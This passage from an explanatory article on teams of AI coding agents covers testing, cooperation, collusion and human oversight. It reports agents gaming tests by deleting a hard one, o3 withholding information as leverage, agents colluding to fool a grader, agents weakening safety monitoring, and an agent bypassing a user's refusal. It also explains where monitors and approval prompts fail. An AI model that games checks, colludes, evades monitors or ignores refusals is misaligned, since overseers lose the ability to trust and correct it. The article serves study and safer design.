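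and it has risen from 0.9 to 1 while the program has stayed the same. If a hook requires all tests to pass, the team can now mark the task complete.

This is reward hacking, because the measure improved and the software didn't. But a person searching the transcript would find no plan to cheat, because neither agent proposed one and each message looks reasonable on its own. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the pair for r could strengthen this behavior, since deleting a hard test would earn as much reward as fixing the code and take fewer steps.

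Nobody seems to have directly measured whether well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team. The nearest evidence is from Shen and colleagues' news task. The agent writing the evaluation script devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent responsible for the ranking engine for approval. That agent had built a more balanced ranking itself, but approved the script without mentioning the conflict. More generally, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and then approve the work.

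An experiment could measure how common the problem is. Researchers would write a second set of tests, hide it from the team, and compare the program's scores on the two sets after each round of revisions. If the difference grew only when the coder could message the tester, the conversation would be the cause. If it grew as much when the tester worked alone from the request, ordinary oversights would be a more likely cause.

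### Help that costs nothing

Coding agents also need to help each other, for instance by answering a question about a date format. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, ICML, 2026) tested whether models help each other when they lose nothing by it.

Ten agents running on the same model played 20 rounds. They began with different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always had two tasks, each of which needed four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, for free and without limit, and it kept a copy of anything it sent. A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent that submitted it, so sending a piece did not change the sender's own revenue. But the instructions told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

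The best policy is for each agent to request everything it needs, send everything others request and submit immediately. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 200 tasks (10 × 2 × 20/2). A simple program that followed this policy finished 204.

The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. When the system sent all the requests, the agents mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggested that they were withholding information. When the system answered every request truthfully, a low score suggested that the agents requested too little or failed to submit. The first three columns below are percentages of the 204 tasks. The last two show how much the ordinary score changed when the researchers added an explicit protocol or a bonus for sharing.

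| Model | Ordinary | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | With protocol | With bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | +21% | +10% |
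| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | +64% | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the possible total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. o3 could do the work, since it scored 95% when the system supplied the answers. Its written reasoning also suggests unwillingness, as 39% of its private notes included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage. It described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

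The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to share is weaker. In the ordinary game it answered about 95% of requests, yet automating the requests cut its score by two-thirds. An agent whose only problem was unwillingness to share should do about as badly either way. Perhaps the number of automatic requests overwhelmed o3-mini, in which case this measure mixes unwillingness with another kind of inability.

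The protocol had three rules: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The bonus paid the sender $1,000 per piece of information and nearly tripled o3's output to about 100 tasks, which was still only half of what was possible. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack cooperation, but GPT-5-mini's results don't fit this neatly. It scored 95% when the system answered its requests, so competence wasn't its problem, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. One of the three rules is to send information, so a protocol can also fix a lack of cooperation.

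In a third experiment, the researchers hid each agent's memory of public messages, the other agents' revenues and its own earlier notes. GPT-4.1-mini's very low score more than doubled, while Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 15%.

The question in the paper's title remains open. General capability had almost no correlation with the group's score (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), but eight models are too few to rule out a relationship in either direction. The best cooperator, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the strongest models. All eight are now well behind the leading ones. Individual revenues may also have encouraged the agents to compete, and most coding teams have no similar incentive. Still, the protocol is easy to copy. The lead could add "If another agent asks about your file, answer before you continue" to every brief.

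### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three ways groups of agents go wrong. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they fail to work together because their goals differ. In collusion, they work together against someone else's interests.

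When one developer runs every agent for one goal, the main risk is miscoordination, as when two workers choose different date formats. In principle, conflict should not arise, but the agents' roles can cause it, for example if the coder's prompt stresses finishing tasks and the tester's stresses finding bugs. Even with identical instructions, o3 bargained with copies of itself. Conflict becomes much more likely when several people's agents share a project. *Worse Together* (2026) found that giving each user a separate agent can harm the group's results, and notes that such agents may serve competing goals while sharing resources such as the merge queue.

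Common ownership doesn't prevent collusion either. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were all OpenAI's, and most had separate tasks, but they worked together to fool the program they believed would grade them. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Those agents discussed their plans openly, so a monitor reading their messages could have caught them. If a coder and a tester drift towards weak tests, the result is much the same, but a monitor would find no plan in their messages.

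### When agents correct each other

Adding agents also adds chances for one to object. Suppose each of four agents has an independent 50% chance of refusing a harmful job. If a single refusal stops the work, the team refuses 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). If the others carry on without any agent that refuses, the work stops only when all four refuse, which happens 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Copies of one model won't refuse independently, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but the same agents can still make a much safer or much more dangerous team depending on what happens after a refusal. Shen and colleagues' teams followed the second, worse rule, with agents no longer emailing colleagues that had refused or raised ethical concerns.

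Some agents objected in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI quotes one that saw what the group was doing and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to request access, invited a veto, and received one. Some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. None of this stopped the attack, because no agent had the power to halt the others.

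An orchestrator reads the whole request, so it can refuse to build the secret copying feature before any worker starts. It can't refuse a danger that appears only later, in a file or on a screen that a worker sees. The worker then has the evidence but lacks the user's overall purpose, which the orchestrator has. A team could narrow this gap by including that purpose in every brief and letting any worker pause the run. Adding reviewers alone may not be enough, since Shen and colleagues found that simple review steps did not close the gap in their tests.

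The connections between agents can also be trained. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replaced text messages with learned links that pass numerical data between models. Training the links on harmless tasks changed how the team responded to harmful requests, and training them for safety then reduced harmful compliance. The models themselves stayed the same in both cases. Few coding tools communicate this way, but this experiment isolates the effect of the connection better than most experiments do.

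### What developers test

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The 2026 cards include teams, at least in tests of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a BrowseComp score of 74.0% for a single agent and 82.1% for a team, and Anthropic reports 86.6% for a team using Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also checked those team runs for answers reached in unintended ways, found 11 more such answers with an improved detector, and reran the problems with the leaks removed. This checks for one kind of misconduct, but doesn't measure whether a team refuses harmful work or keeps to its task.

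*Section 4a*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says pilot users reported that the model resisted wrong conclusions from its subagents. These reports bear directly on conformity, but they are user feedback with no single-agent comparison.

According to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident, agents are supposed to be isolated from one another in most of its training and evaluation settings, and only some of the samples let a model delegate work to others. The company concluded that its agents "are not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with" and is building training environments that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. This training could stop an agent from obeying a "GO" from an unknown source, but it would not help a worker agent whose own lead gives it a harmful task that looks harmless.

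## What a person can see, trace and stop

A worker may be unable to tell that a harmless-looking task is part of a harmful job, so a person outside the team may have to notice. That person can approve actions before the agents take them, watch the run and, if it fails, work out why. Reading the finished code doesn't replace any of these because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code. For example, if a worker overwrites the user's tasks.txt while testing the to-do list, the code it hands in won't show it.

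### Approving actions beforehand

A short calculation shows the risk in Wu and colleagues' advice to begin with a person always in the loop and drop the person after small-scale success. If a team completes n independent runs without an accident, the highest accident rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That is 26% after ten runs and 3% after 100. The clean runs also had a person in the loop who may have prevented accidents, so they are weaker evidence about the team alone.

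Keeping the person also creates work that grows with the number of agents. If N agents each make r requests an hour, and each request takes s seconds to check, every hour of the run creates N·r·s / 3600 hours of checking. In an invented example, ten agents each ask once every five minutes and a careful answer takes 45 seconds. The supervisor then gets 120 requests an hour, which take an hour and a half to check. One person doing nothing else could keep up with six such agents. With ten, either the agents wait or the person reads less carefully. Groth, the app developer who called himself the bottleneck, describes the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) also describes users who face hundreds of prompts in a session.

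The evidence suggests that people do read less carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence because most prompts are probably for safe commands. A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to Anthropic results reported by Hyrax, a developer blog, testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A supervisor of the ten agents above would reach the 50th prompt in 25 minutes.

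An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic used such results to justify making "auto mode", in which the classifier replaces most prompts, the default on several plans in August 2026. The company has an interest in the result, and testers may take less care than people whose own files are at risk. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is so large that neither point is likely to explain all of it. The classifier also missed 116 dangerous commands, so limits on what agents can reach are still needed.

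Smaller studies found similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do. The reports leave out accidents that careful users prevented, so they can't show how often approval works.

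Even a careful reader may not be able to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. Approving the routine-looking "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains. In the to-do project, "python3 main.py add test" looks just as harmless but could overwrite tasks.txt if the storage code has a fault. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on one line.

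New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, and experienced users give it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes, so some may be watching the agent instead of approving each action, while others may just be tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval can reflect habit or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

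Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may work better. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People apparently read the plans, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. One plan could replace hundreds of prompts from a team of agents, but approval covers only what the plan mentions, and a vaguely worded step could still hide a change to tasks.txt. Another option is to let users grant permission for a defined range of actions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which users did this 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

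No published study seems to have measured how carefully one person approves requests from ten agents at once. The results above suggest that the person would do worse than with one agent, since the requests arrive faster and each belongs to a different task.

### Watching a run

A Claude Code user can open any teammate's transcript but can't realistically read ten long ones at once. An automatic monitor can read everything and alert a person only when something looks wrong. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that follows the whole team instead of checking each agent separately.

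LumiMAS first logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every use of a tool. It then turns the log into two kinds of data. One consists of figures such as duration, token counts and the number of tool calls. The other encodes the text that the models wrote as lists of numbers, so that a program can compare meanings. For each kind, a small neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress the data and rebuild it:

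error = d(X, g(f(X)))

X is the data from a run, f compresses it, g rebuilds it, and d measures the difference between the original and the copy. The network learns the application's usual patterns, so it rebuilds an ordinary run well and a strange one badly. A large difference raises an alarm. A third autoencoder combines the two compressed versions, which helps when an agent's words and actions don't match.

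After LumiMAS raises an alarm, one language-model agent classifies the problem and can dismiss it as benign. Another looks for the first agent that behaved abnormally. For example, an injected instruction that sends a worker into a loop pushes the worker's token count far above normal. Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications and report that it was effective against failures including hallucination, bias, prompt injection and poisoned memory.

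But a run can look normal and still be wrong. Solomon and colleagues acknowledge that LumiMAS doesn't focus on failures to check the work properly. If the lead leaves the overdue rule out of every brief, the workers may take the usual number of steps, write ordinary messages and pass their tests, leaving nothing unusual to detect. The method also needs a stable baseline for normal behavior, so it probably suits a fixed procedure like MetaGPT's, which runs the same roles each time, better than a lead that picks a new team for every request.

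Alarms can also come too late. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,794 runs of coding agents on 89 tasks and found that failures typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Those agents worked alone. In a team, other agents may build on a mistake before anyone notices it.

Developers can test a monitor by planting faults in their own teams of agents. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) offers a tool that adds faults to an existing workflow as it runs. For a shared test, *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 runs from five systems, with ten types of fault and matching fault-free runs. The faults include slow tools, corrupted outputs and messages sent to the wrong agent, so a monitor could score well and still miss a misunderstood request.

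A monitor should also run where the agents it watches have no permission to change it, whether there is one agent or many. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, though it isn't clear that either case involved a team of agents.

### Reading only the lead's summary

Many users will read neither the traces nor the alarms. They will read the lead's final message, which for the to-do list might be "The program is finished, the due-date filter works, and all tests pass." Here is what the traces behind that message could contain:

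```
Lead's brief to B     "Return the tasks due on that day."
B's report            "Not sure whether to include overdue tasks."
Tester's brief        "Check that the filter returns the right tasks."
Tester's report       "4 of 4 tests pass." (no overdue task tested)
```

The summary is accurate about the tests, but the user can't tell from it that the filter breaks the request. The lead left out B's doubt, which is the most useful sentence in the run. The lead is also in a poor position to report its own omission, because it would have to detect that its brief left something out.

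Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how missing information makes failures harder to diagnose. They gave a diagnosing agent the traces of 220 failed runs and asked it to find the cause. With full traces, it found the right step in 30% of cases. That fell to 19% without the inputs each agent had received, and to 17% without information about the system's design as well. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. These traces still contained every agent's output, so a summary of a few lines leaves out much more. But the diagnosing agent was a model, and nobody seems to have run the same test on people.

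A user with little time should probably read the briefs first, because they are short and show what the lead thought the user wanted. Workers could report their doubts and departures from the plan directly to the user, in their own words.

### Explaining a failure afterwards

Failure attribution means finding which agent, at which step, caused a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause with a thought experiment. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the failed run τ, correct agent i's mistake at step t, let the later steps follow from the correction, and call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

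Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Chen and colleagues assign blame differently. Suppose worker A saves dates in the wrong format and the tester misses the fault and approves the program. By the rule above, A caused the failure. Chen and colleagues would blame the tester, because the team could still have recovered until the tester missed the fault. Both answers are reasonable, but they suggest different repairs, one to A's brief and the other to the tests. Accuracy on a benchmark that uses one rule also isn't directly comparable with accuracy on a benchmark that uses the other.

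Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The tasks are research questions, not programming. The short traces have at most ten steps and come from teams that a program assembled, while the long ones come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

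The best results in the paper were 53.5% accuracy in naming the right agent and 14.2% in naming the right step. These figures come from different methods, although the abstract reads as if one method achieved both. When GPT-4o was given the whole trace at once, it had the best accuracy for the agent but found the right step only about 9% of the time. When it was shown the trace one step at a time, it reached 14.2% for the step but only about 32% for the agent. Random guessing would find the step about 12% of the time, so even the better step result was barely above chance. On the longest traces, the accuracy of every method fell to nearly zero.

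Later work has raised these numbers. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on more than 2,000 failures. Some came from planting an error in a successful run, so the cause was known. For runs that had failed on their own, the researchers found the cause by correcting one step at a time until a rerun succeeded. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needed no training. It graphs which steps depend on which, then estimates how correcting each suspect step would change the outcome. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to identify the cause.

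| Accuracy on Who&When | Agent, short | Step, short | Agent, long | Step, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | 53% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| AgenTracer, not given the right answer | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Not reported | 45% | Not reported | 21% |
| Five recent models, plain prompt | 57–67% | 43–52% | 57–82% | 25–39% |

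Recent models with a plain prompt now do about as well as specialized methods on short traces. The specialized methods' lead on long traces is less certain. The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are all consistent with testing on 28 of the benchmark's 58 long traces, in which case one trace is worth 3.6 points. Their long traces averaged 29 steps, while Wang and colleagues give an average of about 52 for the full set, so their cases may have been easier. DCFA also has the advantage of using the correct answer to the original task, which a developer whose to-do list doesn't work may not have.

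Zheng and colleagues also argue that models often represent the answer internally but don't output it. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models, and it located the faulty step far more often than the models did when prompted. For Qwen 7B on short traces, the classifier located it 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the prompted model. But the classifier was trained on labelled failures and the prompted model wasn't, so part of the gap may come from that training.

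Results on coding tasks are no better. On its own set of coding failures, AgenTracer identified the right agent about 72% of the time and the right step only 19%. For SWE-agent, a single agent that fixes reported bugs, Chen and colleagues found the right step in 30% of failures from full traces, and in 34% when their method could also rerun the system from a suspect step. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people labeled every step of 2,620 runs by agents using several leading models. The paper concluded that today's models can't reliably locate failures.

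The other October 2026 result is about identifying the kind of failure rather than its location. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model the trace, along with the team's topology and the failures common in teams of that shape. The model chose among the 14 failure modes in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy. On 851 traces, the added information raised a small GPT model's average F1 score across the modes from 0.173 to 0.350, close to the 0.372 that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without it. GPT-5.4 improved only to 0.399 when given the same information.

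In those traces, though, each topology belonged to a single framework. Only MetaGPT used a shared message pool, so telling the model that the agents shared one, and how often such teams failed in each way, amounted to telling it how MetaGPT usually fails. On a separate set of traces with planted faults and other frameworks, the small model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. Information about topology seems to help a little in general, and much more when the developer already has records of how the same system fails.

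Even weak attribution has uses. On Who&When's long traces, GPT-4o's answer fell within five steps of the correct one in 43% of cases, which could save a person from reading the other hundred steps. All three of the original methods also correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure across many runs. That helps in deciding which agent to improve, but not in finding what went wrong in a particular run. None of these benchmarks includes a run with dozens of agents changing one program at once.

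### Stopping a run and undoing it

A single agent stops when the program that runs its loop makes no more model calls. How to stop a team depends on where its workers run. In a basic AutoGen chat, the agents take turns inside one program, so ending the program ends the chat. Workers that run as separate sessions have their own loops and instructions, so halting only the lead may leave them working with no lead to answer their questions or merge their results. A command that an agent has already started can also keep running after the agent stops.

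Stopping workers one by one takes time. Suppose ten workers each run a command every ten seconds, and a person needs five seconds to find and stop each one. The first runs for five more seconds and the last for 50. Across all ten, that adds up to 275 seconds of work, enough for about 27 commands. A single switch at the point where all tool calls pass, such as the gateway in Kaer, would be faster. It would block every new call whatever the lead or the workers did, although it couldn't stop a call that had already gone through.

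Refusing one action doesn't reliably stop an agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. In a team, the task could pass to a different worker that never received the refusal.

No published study seems to have measured how quickly a team of coding agents stops. Researchers could easily measure this by halting the lead agent at random moments and counting the commands that workers run afterwards. They should also record what the workers leave behind, because a worker stopped halfway may leave broken files and a task still marked "in progress". Separate worktrees make this easier to clean up, because a developer can delete the stopped worker's copy.

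Checkpoints save the state of the workflow, so restoring one undoes only what happened inside it.

| What the team did | Does restoring a checkpoint undo it? | What else might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanged messages and changed its plan | Yes, if the checkpoint includes them | |
| Changed code that git tracks | No | Returning to an earlier commit |
| Overwrote tasks.txt, which git doesn't track | No | A backup |
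| Published a faulty version | No | Withdrawing it, though some users may have installed it |
| Sent private data to a stranger | No | Nothing can reliably get it back |

If a checkpoint dates from before the agents published a version, the restored agents have no record of publishing it and may publish it again. A developer should therefore check what has changed outside the workflow before letting the agents continue.

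Choosing a checkpoint also requires some idea of when the run went wrong. A checkpoint saved after the mistake will bring it back, while one saved long before it makes the agents repeat good work. Since attribution still identifies the wrong step in most long runs, restoring a checkpoint from well before the suspected step is safer. Any files or memories that agents wrote outside the workflow need a separate check, because restoring a checkpoint won't remove an error or a planted instruction there.
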